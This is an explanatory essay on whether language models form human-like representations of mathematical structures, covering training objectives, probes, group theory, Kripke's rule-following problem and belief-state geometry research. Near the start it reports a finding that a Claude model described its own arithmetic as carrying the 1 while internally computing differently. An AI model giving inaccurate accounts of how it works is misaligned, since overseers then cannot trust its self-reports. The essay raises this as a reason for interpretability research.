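# Do language models learn human-like abstract representations of mathematical structures, and what evidence would tell?

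## Background: text prediction, activations and mathematical structure

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast quantity of text to predict how a passage continues. Nobody programs arithmetic into it, yet it will answer 36 + 59 with 95, and researchers disagree about what that answer shows. A mathematician who adds 36 and 59 uses an idea of addition that applies to every pair of integers, stays the same whether the numbers are written in digits or Roman numerals, and includes facts like $a + b = b + a$. The model may have learned something close to that idea, or something that gives 95 here but has none of that generality.

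The answer 95 does not show how a model reached it, since a memorised table of sums and the longhand method taught in school would both give 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a Claude model instead used parallel calculations, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked the model for its method, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do sums separately. If so, a model's own account of its arithmetic is poor evidence of how it does the arithmetic.

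Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two organisations from the community around Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. The dispute is therefore now about how models do mathematics rather than whether they can.

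### Predicting the next token

A model works on tokens, which are chunks of text drawn from a fixed list. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the notes to a lecture for mathematicians, Williamson (2026) splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of which make up the word "echidna". Numerals and plus signs are tokens like any others.

Given the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}$, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and $p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$ for the probability it assigns to the token that in fact came next. The loss on a text of $n$ tokens is

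$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the training text contains "36 + 59 = 95" and 95 is a single token. The model's loss on that token is about 0.1 if it gives 95 a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives 95 a probability of 0.01. The training program averages the loss over a batch of texts, computes which small change to each parameter would lower it, makes those changes and repeats this with the next batch. This procedure is gradient descent, and developers call this whole phase pretraining.

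A model that gets a low loss on text it has not seen must be doing something other than looking up counts of what usually follows what. The information theorist Claude Shannon tried using tables of letter and word frequencies for English in 1948, but the work soon became too laborious. Collecting more text doesn't solve the problem, because many possible phrases will still be missing. Williamson notes that when he wrote, Google could find no page with the phrase "tickled an echidna". Likewise, most sums of two ten-digit numbers have never appeared anywhere.

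The formula depends only on the probabilities the network assigns, so two networks with the same probabilities have the same loss, however differently they work inside. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, concludes that pretraining aims to simulate the patterns of reasoning in human texts and that nobody designed it to teach reasoning. Williamson concludes nearly the opposite. He hides one token in the middle of a proof from Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. Any mathematician can guess that the missing token names a point, but only a reader who follows the geometry can be almost certain which point. He argues that a system that is very good at this task therefore "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

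The qualifier "some sort" matters because the example shows that good prediction can require keeping track of the geometry, but leaves open whether a model does so in the way a geometer does. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, although a person solving an equation is thinking about neither. What a system was selected for is separate from how it works inside, so we can't conclude that a language model has no mathematical concepts because it was trained to predict text, or that it has concepts like ours because it predicts well.

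### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Pretraining is only the first phase. Developers then adjust the model further, and for mathematics and code a central method, according to *MInTRL* (2026), is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a problem $x$ whose correct answer $y^*$ is on file and writes out a full response $y$, and a program checks the result. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the usual reward as

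$$R(y, y^*) = \mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^*],$$

which is 1 if the answer matches the one on file, differences of formatting aside, and 0 if it does not. Training adjusts the parameters so as to raise the expected reward over many problems.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, its experimental model, R1-Zero, produced 16 responses. The training program scored each one, subtracted the average score of the 16 and divided by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right response gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then changes the parameters to make responses with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable. During this training, the model's average score on AIME 2024, an American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Later models have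 scored higher, but the result is still of interest because DeepSeek showed the model no worked solutions by people in this phase.

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero equally weighted rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. It left the reasoning otherwise unconstrained, on the hypothesis that patterns set by humans might limit the model. One result was reasoning that mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and found that it slightly lowered performance. So making written reasoning more readable can make the answers slightly less accurate. This is weak evidence about the model's internal representations, because the written reasoning is output and R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on human text.

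Pretraining trains the model to predict whatever the text says, including common mistakes. In this second phase, a method that fails on unusual problems loses reward whenever those problems come up. But the accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, so any internal procedure that reaches it earns the same reward of 1.

### Activations, probes and interventions

To find out which procedure a model uses, researchers look at the numbers it computes between input and output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network made of layers. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of $N$ numbers, where $N$ is typically in the thousands. The first layer takes the whole sequence of vectors $(v_1^0, \dots, v_n^0)$ and computes a new sequence $(v_1^1, \dots, v_n^1)$ of the same shape, and each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before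 it. After the final layer, the network converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

These vectors are the model's activations. The network computes them afresh for every input, whereas its parameters stay fixed once training ends. When a model reads "36 + 59 =", it computes its prediction from the top layer's vector at the equals sign, so that vector has to contain whatever favours 95 over 94. From here on, "internal representation" means a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and that the network uses. Researchers have a tool for testing each of these two conditions.

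A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a language model's activations. To look for evenness, for example, a researcher runs the language model on many numbers, records the activation vector $v$ for each, labels it even or odd, and searches for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot v + b$ is positive for the even numbers and negative for the odd ones. If the probe works on numbers it was not fitted to, the activations contain information about evenness, though the language model may not use it.

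A causal intervention tests whether a model uses the information represented in its activations. The researcher changes part of the activations while the model is running and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. For example, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. They hypothesized that it had first worked out "Texas" and then looked up the capital. When they replaced the activation pattern for Texas with the one for California, without changing the question, the answer became Sacramento.

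### Modular arithmetic and groups

To study mathematical structure, researchers have to define what the activations might represent, which is harder than naming a concept like Dallas or Texas. Much of the research uses structures small enough to write out in full.

Arithmetic modulo $n$ keeps only the remainder after division by $n$. A clock face uses $n = 12$. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so $9 + 5 = 2$ modulo 12. Addition modulo 10 gives the last digit of a sum. In $36 + 59$, the last digits add to $6 + 9 = 15$, which leaves remainder 5, so the sum ends in 5.

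The numbers $0, 1, \dots, n-1$ with this addition form a group. A group is a set $G$ with an operation $\star$ that combines any two elements into an element of $G$, subject to three axioms:

- Associativity: $(a \star b) \star c = a \star (b \star c)$ for all $a$, $b$ and $c$.
- Identity: there is an element $e$ with $a \star e = e \star a = a$ for every $a$.
- Inverses: every $a$ has a partner $a^{-1}$ with $a \star a^{-1} = a^{-1} \star a = e$.

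Under addition modulo 12, the identity is 0 and the inverse of 5 is 7. The integers also form a group under ordinary addition. This group is infinite, and the inverse of 36 in it is −36.

Addition is commutative, meaning that $a \star b = b \star a$ for every pair, but many group operations are not. For example, the six ways of rearranging three books on a shelf form a group called the symmetric group $S_3$, whose operation is doing one rearrangement and then another. If the books start in the order A, B, C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. In general, the symmetric group $S_n$ consists of the $n!$ ways of rearranging $n$ objects. The dihedral groups are another family, each made up of the $2n$ rotations and reflections that carry a regular polygon with $n$ sides onto itself.

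A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group under the same operation. In the integers modulo 6 under addition, $\{0, 2, 4\}$ is a subgroup because it contains 0, the sum of any two members, and the inverse of each member. The set $\{0, 1, 2\}$ is not a subgroup, since $1 + 2 = 3$ is outside it. The rotations in a dihedral group form a subgroup.

Two groups are isomorphic if a one-to-one relabelling turns one into the other and preserves every relation. Addition modulo 4 on $\{0, 1, 2, 3\}$ and multiplication modulo 5 on $\{1, 2, 3, 4\}$ look unrelated. Relabel as follows:

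| Addition modulo 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The sum $1 + 2 = 3$ in the upper row becomes $2 \times 4 = 8$ in the lower row. Since 8 equals 3 modulo 5, and the label below 3 is also 3, the results match. The same holds for all sixteen combinations, so mathematicians regard the two as one group written in two notations. Groups with the same number of elements can still differ in structure. Addition modulo 6 and $S_3$ both have six elements, but no relabelling can turn one into the other because addition modulo 6 is commutative and $S_3$ isn't.

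A network can also give correct answers for a finite group without learning the group's structure. The table for addition modulo 100, for example, has 10,000 entries, which a network could simply store. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict group operations and tested, among other things, whether a network gives the same answer to $a \star b$ and $b \star a$. They point out that any network with perfect accuracy on a commutative group passes that test, even if it is only a look-up table. They therefore also examined activations and left some elements out of training. A person who understands commutativity can say that 2,483,402 + 5,840,202 equals 5,840,202 + 2,483,402 without having worked with either number before.

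### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability is the study of what trained networks compute internally. Anthropic hopes to use it to check whether a model is aligned with human values, since what the model writes about itself may not show this. Interpretability tools depend on human concepts, because researchers choose the labels that a probe learns to read and form the hypotheses that an intervention tests. The available labels will fit a model that divides up its subject roughly as people do. If the model divides it up differently, a probe for whether a number is even could work well and still miss the quantity that the model mostly relies on.

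*Automation Without Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a small network trained on modular addition. Without being taught to, the network learned a method built from discrete Fourier transforms, which treats adding numbers as rotating around a circle. The researchers could decode the method only because they recognised its Fourier structure. The result may give some reason for optimism, since the network arrived at mathematics that people already knew. But if it had learned an equally orderly method that no one had yet invented, the same researchers might have seen only noise.

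How often that would happen in a large model depends on how closely its concepts resemble ours. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) predicts that they will be similar, because training on formal and informal mathematics should lead a model to reason with abstractions like those mathematicians use. Others argue that training on text has a different result.

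## Three different claims: tracking a structure, independence from notation, and likeness to human concepts

The prediction that language models will come to share mathematicians' abstractions combines three claims. The first is that relations among a model's internal states mirror relations among mathematical objects, and that the model's answers depend on this correspondence. The second is that the model uses the same internal states whatever notation a problem is written in. The third is that the model organises its mathematics as people do. Any of these can be true without the others, so an experiment that supports one may leave the other two open.

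### One group in two notations

A group with six elements shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Addition modulo 6, on the numbers 0 to 5, is isomorphic to multiplication modulo 7, on the numbers 1 to 6. The relabelling sends $n$ to $3^n$ modulo 7. The bottom row of the table gives the remainders of $n$ on division by 2 and by 3.

| Addition modulo 6: $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
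|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 7: $3^n$ | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Remainders of $n$ modulo 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |

The relabelling works because $3^a \times 3^b = 3^{a+b}$, and because $3^6 = 729$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, so only the exponent's remainder modulo 6 matters. For example, the sum $2 + 3 = 5$ becomes $2 \times 6 = 12$, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7, and 5 is the label for 5.

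Now imagine four systems that answer questions in both notations.

The simplest is a lookup table. It stores 36 sums and 36 products, and nothing connects one entry with another.

A remainder system converts each number in a sum into the pair in the bottom row and adds the pairs part by part. For $2 + 3$ it computes $(0, 2) + (1, 0) = (1, 2)$, the pair for 5. Every number from 0 to 5 has its own pair because 2 and 3 have no common factor. The same pairs work for the products, with a different meaning. The first part is 0 if the number is a square modulo 7 (1, 2 or 4) and 1 if it isn't. The second part identifies which of the sets {1, 6}, {3, 4} and {2, 5} contains the number. The system looks peculiar, but researchers have found remainder-based methods in small trained networks.

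A patchwork uses several narrow rules. If the ordinary sum is below 6, it gives that sum. If the sum is exactly 6, it gives 0. For larger sums, it gives one less than the other number if one of the numbers is 5, and 0 otherwise. These rules are right for 33 of the 36 sums and fail on $3 + 4$, $4 + 3$ and $4 + 4$. Someone who didn't test those three would see a perfect score. The patchwork also breaks associativity, since it makes $(4 + 4) + 1$ equal to 1 and $4 + (4 + 1)$ equal to 3. It needs another set of rules for the products.

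Finally, a mathematician sees the sums and the products as the same cyclic group, meaning a group in which repeatedly combining one element with itself produces all the others. That element can be 1 in the sums and 3 in the products. She can carry facts from one to the other without recalculating them. For example, the numbers that give 3 when tripled modulo 6 are 1, 3 and 5. The table turns these into 3, 6 and 5, and it turns the result, 3, into 6, so 3, 6 and 5 must be the numbers whose cube is 6 modulo 7.

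### Tracking a structure

Let $G$ be a group with operation $*$, and let $S$ be a set of internal states of a model. The core of tracking is a map $f$ from $G$ to $S$, together with an operation $\circ$ on the states, such that

$$f(a * b) = f(a) \circ f(b)$$

for all $a$ and $b$ in $G$. Mathematicians call such a map a homomorphism. Combining two elements and then encoding the result leads to the same state as encoding the elements and then combining their states. In the remainder system, $f(2) = (0, 2)$ and $f(3) = (1, 0)$, and $\circ$ is addition part by part. In a real network the activations for "2" vary with the surrounding text, so $f(2)$ has to be a pattern that those activations share.

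To track the whole group, $f$ must give different elements different states, which the equation alone does not guarantee. A map that sends all six numbers to one state satisfies the equation, although that state carries no information. A map that keeps only whether a number is odd or even also satisfies it, but a model with such a map tracks only parity.

The freedom to define the operation $\circ$ creates a more serious loophole. Given any six distinguishable states, however unrelated, we can assign a different one to each number and define $f(a) \circ f(b)$ as the state assigned to $a + b$. The equation then holds by definition, for the lookup table as well as for anything else. Philosophers who try to explain mental representation by similarity of structure have long had this problem, because with enough freedom in choosing the relations, almost anything has the same structure as almost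 anything else.

A common remedy is to count only the correspondences that a system exploits. Many cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is at particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. The pattern of activation among the cells therefore matches which places are near each other. Before a run, these cells can fire in sequence while the rat stays still, and on one account the rat picks an efficient route by picking the sequence that finishes soonest. The match then explains how the rat gets to its destination. Vervet monkeys, by contrast, have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One could rank the calls to match how high off the ground each predator lives, but monkeys don't compare the calls with one another, so the ranking doesn't explain their behaviour.

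*Structural representations* describes an exploited similarity as a "fuel of success" and makes this precise with an interventionist account of causation, on which one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second. In the six-element group, if a researcher changes the first part of the remainder system's state for 2 from 0 to 1, the state becomes $(1, 2)$, the one for 5, and the answer to $2 + 3$ changes from 5 to 2. Every other sum that includes a single 2 also shifts by 3. By contrast, altering one entry of the lookup table changes only one of its 36 answers.

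So a model tracks a group if it has a one-to-one map $f$ that satisfies the equation, carries out $\circ$ by a common procedure for all pairs, and produces output that depends on the result. A model can meet the second condition to different degrees. The patchwork's rule for 5 correctly captures part of the group's structure, since adding 5 modulo 6 is the same as subtracting 1, but it covers only the sums that contain a 5. None of the patchwork's rules covers the whole group.

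### Independence from notation

Suppose a model encodes the numbers in sums modulo 6 by a map $f$ and the numbers in products modulo 7 by a map $h$. Its representation of the group is notation-independent if

$$h(3^n) = f(n)$$

for every $n$, with $3^n$ taken modulo 7, and if the same operation $\circ$ combines the states in both cases. The model would then need to translate only when it reads the question and when it writes the answer. In between, "2 + 3 modulo 6" and "2 × 6 modulo 7" would be the same calculation.

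This is a much stronger requirement than a shared state for "5", "five" and "V", which are three names for one number. The 3 in the sum and the 6 in the product are different numbers that play the same role. A model could use one state for all three names and still treat the two groups as unrelated.

Tracking a structure and being independent of notation can each occur without the other. If the remainder system kept separate copies of its procedure for sums and products, it would track the group in both notations without being independent of notation, because damage to one copy would leave the other working. A model that converted "two plus three" and "2 + 3" to the same state and then looked up the answer would be independent of notation, but it wouldn't track the structure of addition because it would have no procedure for adding.

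A model should not be expected to translate between every pair of isomorphic groups. For any prime $p$, the numbers 1 to $p - 1$ under multiplication modulo $p$ form a cyclic group, which is isomorphic to the numbers 0 to $p - 2$ under addition modulo $p - 1$. But when $p$ has hundreds of digits and is well chosen, nobody knows an efficient way to recover $n$ from the $n$th power of a generator on an ordinary computer, and some widely used encryption depends on that difficulty. Mathematicians therefore know that the two groups are isomorphic, but generally can't work out which element of the additive group corresponds to a given element of the multiplicative one. A model's failure to translate is informative only when the groups are small enough that a person could do it.

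### An odd encoding need not be wrong

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, gives a reason not to conclude that the remainder system has misunderstood what 5 is just because it represents a number as a pair.

He imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before arithmetic. Their fathers then tell them which sets the numbers are. Both learn that 1 is the set whose only member is the empty set. For Ernie, the number after $x$ is the set that contains $x$ and all the members of $x$. For Johnny, it is the set whose only member is $x$. Both boys can prove all the usual laws of arithmetic and can count marbles, but they disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. Ernie says it is, because each of his numbers contains all the smaller ones. Johnny says it isn't, because the only member of his 17 is 16. No fact about arithmetic could settle the matter,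 and the ordinary people they ask have no answer.

Benacerraf concludes that 3 is neither set. To be 3 is to come after 2 and before 4, and "any object can play the role of 3". Philosophers still argue about whether numbers are objects in some other sense, but this section needs only the narrower point that Ernie and Johnny make no mathematical mistakes, even though one could say that the other's numbers have the wrong members. Mathematics fixes its objects only up to isomorphism, so a network that represents 5 as $(1, 2)$, or as a position on a circle, has made no mathematical error either.

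Benacerraf requires any encoding of the numbers to let someone who knows which numbers two expressions stand for work out in finitely many steps which is greater. He describes an ordering of the positive integers that has a first element, a second and so on, but is unusable as the numbers because no procedure can determine which of two elements comes later. He also insists, against Quine, that an account of number must explain counting. By these standards, a model that represents the correct pattern of relations still lacks a concept of number if it cannot compute with the pattern or use it to count things.

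Two equally correct encodings can differ in which tasks they make easy. If ordinary integers are encoded as remainders, it is easy to tell whether a number is even but laborious to tell which of two numbers is bigger. Written numerals make both tasks easy. These differences would show up in a model's speed or errors, and they are part of what it means for two mathematically equivalent systems to be organised differently.

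### Plus and quus

The examples so far depend on the assumption that a system that gives correct sums is adding. Saul Kripke questioned that assumption in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks for $68 + 57$ and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus. The quus of two numbers is their ordinary sum if both are below 57, and otherwise it is 5. If you meant quus, you should now have answered 5. The sceptic asks what makes it true that you meant plus, since everything you did in the past fits both functions equally well.

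This is a problem about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" and endorsed neither the argument nor the answer he found in Wittgenstein. Two direct replies have received the most discussion, according to the encyclopedia's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*. Reductive dispositionalists say that you mean plus because you are disposed to answer 125, even if no one has ever asked you. Non-reductionists say that meaning plus is a basic fact about you, and that the sceptic has no right to demand an explanation in other terms.

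The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists three difficulties for the dispositional reply: finitude, systematic error and normativity. Your dispositions are finite, because some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. Some people regularly forget to carry, but this is a mistake in addition rather than the correct computation of another function. Your dispositions determine what you will answer, while meaning plus is supposed to determine what you ought to answer. *The Rule-Following Considerations* traces the problem of finitude to the "infinitary character" of meaning plus, which has consequences for every pair of numbers.

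In the answer that Kripke found in Wittgenstein, as *Rule-Following and the Irreducibility of Intentional States* summarises it, no fact short of a whole community's practice of adding and of attributing meanings determines whether a person means plus or another function.

Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that language models make the problem practical. A model is trained on finitely many examples, and infinitely many functions agree on those examples but differ elsewhere. Their version of quus differs from plus only above some enormous total. They add that even repeated tests of a single sum prove little, since a model might answer $2 + 2 = 4$ everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof. So even for a finite group such as the integers modulo 6, a researcher can check all 36 sums but cannot check them in every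 possible context.

Tanswell and Berg consider the objection that people also learn from finitely many examples. They reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that we know from long experience that people rarely extrapolate differently from one another and soon correct the difference when they do. They consider a language model more like an alien intelligence, and take the strange answers that models sometimes give as evidence that it may well extrapolate differently from people.

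The reply gives a good reason to expect agreement among people, but it is less decisive about models. A model trained on human writing has been exposed to much of human culture, though it lacks a human body, and we can learn from experience how it extrapolates, as we do with people. How often models answer strangely also varies from one model to the next and has to be measured.

*Explaining away Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that anyone answering Kripke's sceptic may cite any fact in the universe, including facts the speaker doesn't know. This helps researchers who study a network, because they can inspect every parameter and activation. If they find that the network adds digit by digit and carries, they can predict its answer to $68 + 57$ without having tested it, which they couldn't do from a list of past answers alone. The philosophical problem remains, because sufficiently long numbers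 will exceed what the network can handle. Researchers can call its answers to those sums failed addition, rather than successful computation of some other function, only if they have already decided that it was adding, as they do with people.

### What a human concept is like

Judging whether a model's concepts are like a mathematician's requires some account of the mathematician's. The best-known descriptions come from mathematicians and teachers reflecting on their own experience.

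The geometer William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, lists seven ways to think of the derivative of a function. It is the slope of a tangent line, an instantaneous speed, what the graph looks like under an ever stronger microscope, or a set of rules for symbols, such as the one that turns $x^n$ into $nx^{n-1}$. It is also a ratio of infinitesimal changes, the best linear approximation near a point, and a condition about $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. He skips to number 37, which defines it through a flat connection on a bundle, and says that the list could go on forever. He remembers learning each idea as something new and working to reconcile it with the others. The differences between the ideas begin to disappear once someone writes them out as precise definitions.

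Thurston attributes this variety to how the mind works. He thinks people do mathematics with several loosely connected faculties, including language, spatial sense, deduction, association, trained responses and a sense of processes in time. His account rests on his own introspection. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article prompted his essay, replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that understanding has many levels, and that Thurston was describing the one a teacher might want for students.

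If Thurston is roughly right, a model that used a single encoding for everything would be unlike a mathematician in that respect. Finding that a model uses several methods side by side, like Claude's two parallel calculations for 36 + 59, would not show that its concepts are alien. Thurston's many ways of thinking about the derivative do differ from a patchwork of rules. Each applies to a broad range of functions, while each rule in a patchwork covers a few cases. A mathematician also knows that they all concern the same thing and can switch between them when she gets stuck.

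In *On the Dual Nature of Mathematical Conceptions*, the education researcher Anna Sfard (1991) distinguishes a concept, which is the official mathematical idea, from a conception, which is the cluster of images and associations that the idea evokes in a person. A person with an operational conception sees the idea as a process, while a person with a structural conception sees it as an object. For example, a function can be seen as a procedure for getting from one number to another or as a set of ordered pairs. Sfard thinks deep understanding requires both kinds of conception.

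Sfard proposes that learners usually begin with the process and reach the object in three stages. In interiorization, they become skilled enough to go through the process in their heads. In condensation, they come to treat it as a single step, with an input and an output. In reification, they suddenly see it as a thing with properties of its own, to which they can apply new processes. A child who works out $2 + 3$ on a six-hour clock first counts three steps on from 2. Later, "add 3" becomes one move, a half turn. Eventually the child sees the half turn as an object, which forms a group with the other turns. Sfard says her scheme has "a highly speculative character".

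Gilmore and Inglis (2008), in *Process- and Object-Based Thinking in Arithmetic*, tested the proposed order. They gave 48 missing-number problems to children of eight to ten at an English school and analysed the answers of 53 of them. Half the problems had a shortcut, as in $15 + 12 - 12$, which a child can solve by seeing that the last two numbers cancel. The others, such as $11 + 11 - 7$, required calculation. The children fell into three clusters:

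| Children | Correct with a shortcut | Correct by calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 91% | 79% |
| 17 | 25% | 15% |
| 19 | 81% | 33% |

The 19 children in the bottom row could treat "−12" as an object that undoes "+12", but they calculated badly. If the process always came first, some children should have calculated well but missed the shortcut, and Gilmore and Inglis found no cluster of such children. They chose numbers at or just beyond the limit of what the age group could calculate, so the low scores may partly reflect hard sums. They also tested each child at only one age, so the experiment cannot show the order in which any child learned the two skills. It does show that children in neighbouring school years can differ in how they understand something as simple as subtraction.

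So a claim that a representation is "human-like" needs to specify which people and which measure. For example, people may differ on which number modulo 6 is most similar to 2. A person who pictures a clock will say 1 or 3. An algebraist may say 4, because 2 and 4 are the only numbers for which repeated addition, starting from 0, first returns to 0 after three steps. In the remainder system, 5 is close to 2, since their pairs, $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 2)$, have the same second part. The algebraist also knows the remainder pairs from a standard theorem and could use them if a problem called for it.

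Psychology has no agreed measure either. Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, turned nine theories of concepts into procedures for sorting the same items into categories and compared each with human judgements. The theories gave different results. Shani also lists thirteen things people do with concepts, such as comparing, combining, generalising and revising them, and finds that none of ten mathematical frameworks supports them all without additions.

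A workable definition of "human-like" specifies a group of people, a task and a measure, such as similarity judgements, errors, or transfer from one kind of problem to another. A model is human-like on that measure if it differs from the people about as much as they differ from one another. A model could meet this definition without tracking any mathematical structure. For example, it might learn from text which numbers people mention together, and match their similarity judgements while being unable to add. Researchers have compared models with people on judgements, errors and brain recordings, and a match on one of these does not guarantee a match on the others.

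### Four possibilities

For a given model and a given structure, these distinctions leave four main possibilities.

| Possibility | What happens inside the model | Example with addition modulo 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks and human-like | One procedure covers the structure, and its organisation matches people's on a stated measure | Turns of a six-hour clock, which combine with one another |
| Tracks but organised differently | One procedure covers the structure, but its organisation does not match people's on that measure | Pairs of remainders modulo 2 and 3 |
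| Patchwork | Narrow rules each cover some of the cases | Separate rules for small sums, sums of exactly 6, and sums with a 5 |
| Association of text without tracking | Strings of symbols lead to other strings, with no use of relations among the numbers | "4 + 4 modulo 6" leads to "2" because the two have occurred together |

A lookup table belongs in the bottom row even when all 36 of its answers are right. The boundaries between rows are not sharp. A patchwork whose rules each cover a single sum is a lookup table, and one whose rules are broad enough and fit together comes close to tracking the structure. A single model can also belong in different rows for different structures. For example, it might track addition modulo 10 but rely on association for the symmetric group $S_5$. Independence from notation is a separate question in every row, because a model that tracks a group in familiar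 symbols may use only a patchwork of rules when the same group is written in unfamiliar ones.

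## The argument that learning from text yields abstractions unlike a mathematician's

Sceptics argue that the way developers train a language model makes it unlikely to share a mathematician's concepts. The argument has four premises:

1. The training objective rewards predicting text, not being right about mathematics.
2. Mathematical text records results and leaves out the thinking behind them.
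3. Many internal organisations produce the same outputs.
4. Gradient descent does not favour the organisation that a mathematician has.

Writers defend different premises and do not all draw the same conclusion. The weaker conclusion is that a model's abstractions differ from a mathematician's. A model that adds modulo 6 using pairs of remainders would be an example, even though it tracks the group. The stronger conclusion is that models track no mathematical structure and have only patchworks of rules or associations between strings.

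The premises support the weaker conclusion much better than the stronger one. Premises 3 and 4 concern which internal organisation a network learns when many would produce the same outputs, and some of those organisations track the mathematical structure. To reach the stronger conclusion, a sceptic must also claim that training never makes tracking the structure worthwhile, and only premise 1 could support that claim.

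### Premise 1: the objective rewards prediction

Suppose a web forum discusses the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. If 60% of the replies in the training text give 10, a model minimizes its average loss on them by giving 10 a probability of 0.6. The loss formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is correct, so premise 1 is literally true of pretraining.

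The model may still work out the right answer, because most sums in print are correct and adding may be the most efficient way to predict their results. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about children, who learn to add partly because adding is the only way to predict a teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Even on the forum, a model would predict better if it computed the right answer, recognised the tempting wrong one, and judged from the earlier posts which kind of writer was about to reply.

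Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has claimed that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. Shai, Riechers and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote him and make a version of his claim precise enough to test. They treat text as the output of a hidden process, a machine that moves at random among a few states and emits a symbol at each move. A network that reads the text receives only the symbols.

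One of their examples is a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random symbol, and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states, one for each kind of symbol that can come next, so its state is in effect a position modulo 3. A reader who joins midway should give each state a probability of 1/3. Write $\eta$ for the list of these probabilities. For each symbol $x$, let $T^{(x)}$ be the table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the machine, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Once the reader has seen $x$, the new list is

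$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator adds up the entries of the numerator. If the reader sees a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random symbol that happened to be 1. The first is twice as likely, so the reader should now give probability 2/3 to the random symbol coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If a second 1 follows, it must have been the random symbol, and the reader knows the position for certain.

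Researchers call the list $\eta$ a belief state. It contains more than the odds for the next symbol. After a 1 and then a 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the symbol after that is 1 three times out of four. When the reader knows that the random symbol is next, the odds for the next symbol are the same, but the symbol after that is always 0. A reader has to distinguish the two cases to predict the whole future as well as possible.

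With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the points that a reader can reach form a fractal. The experimenters trained a small transformer, with four layers and activation vectors of 64 numbers, to predict sequences from Mess3. They then fitted a linear regression from its final activations to the belief states, and found the fractal in a plane within the activation space. Early in training, the fractal lacked detail. As a control, they shuffled the pairing of belief states with inputs, and the regression then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

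The result is less decisive than it looks because, in Mess3, the belief state and the next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other. A network that kept only those probabilities would show the same fractal. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six existing language models prompts of 20,000 symbols, written as letters such as F and Q, from each of 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed. Once the models' predictions had settled, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. In processes where a belief state contains more than the next-symbol probabilities, the activations also contained more. When the researchers overwrote the relevant part of the activations with values for the correct belief state, the model predicted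 about as well as before. When they used values for an unrelated belief state, it predicted much worse.

The models' predictions were still some way from optimal. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the six, typically predicted about as well as a rule that looks only at the last three to five symbols, and the experimenters had chosen processes that the models could predict well. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have found the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design, so it is not limited to transformers.

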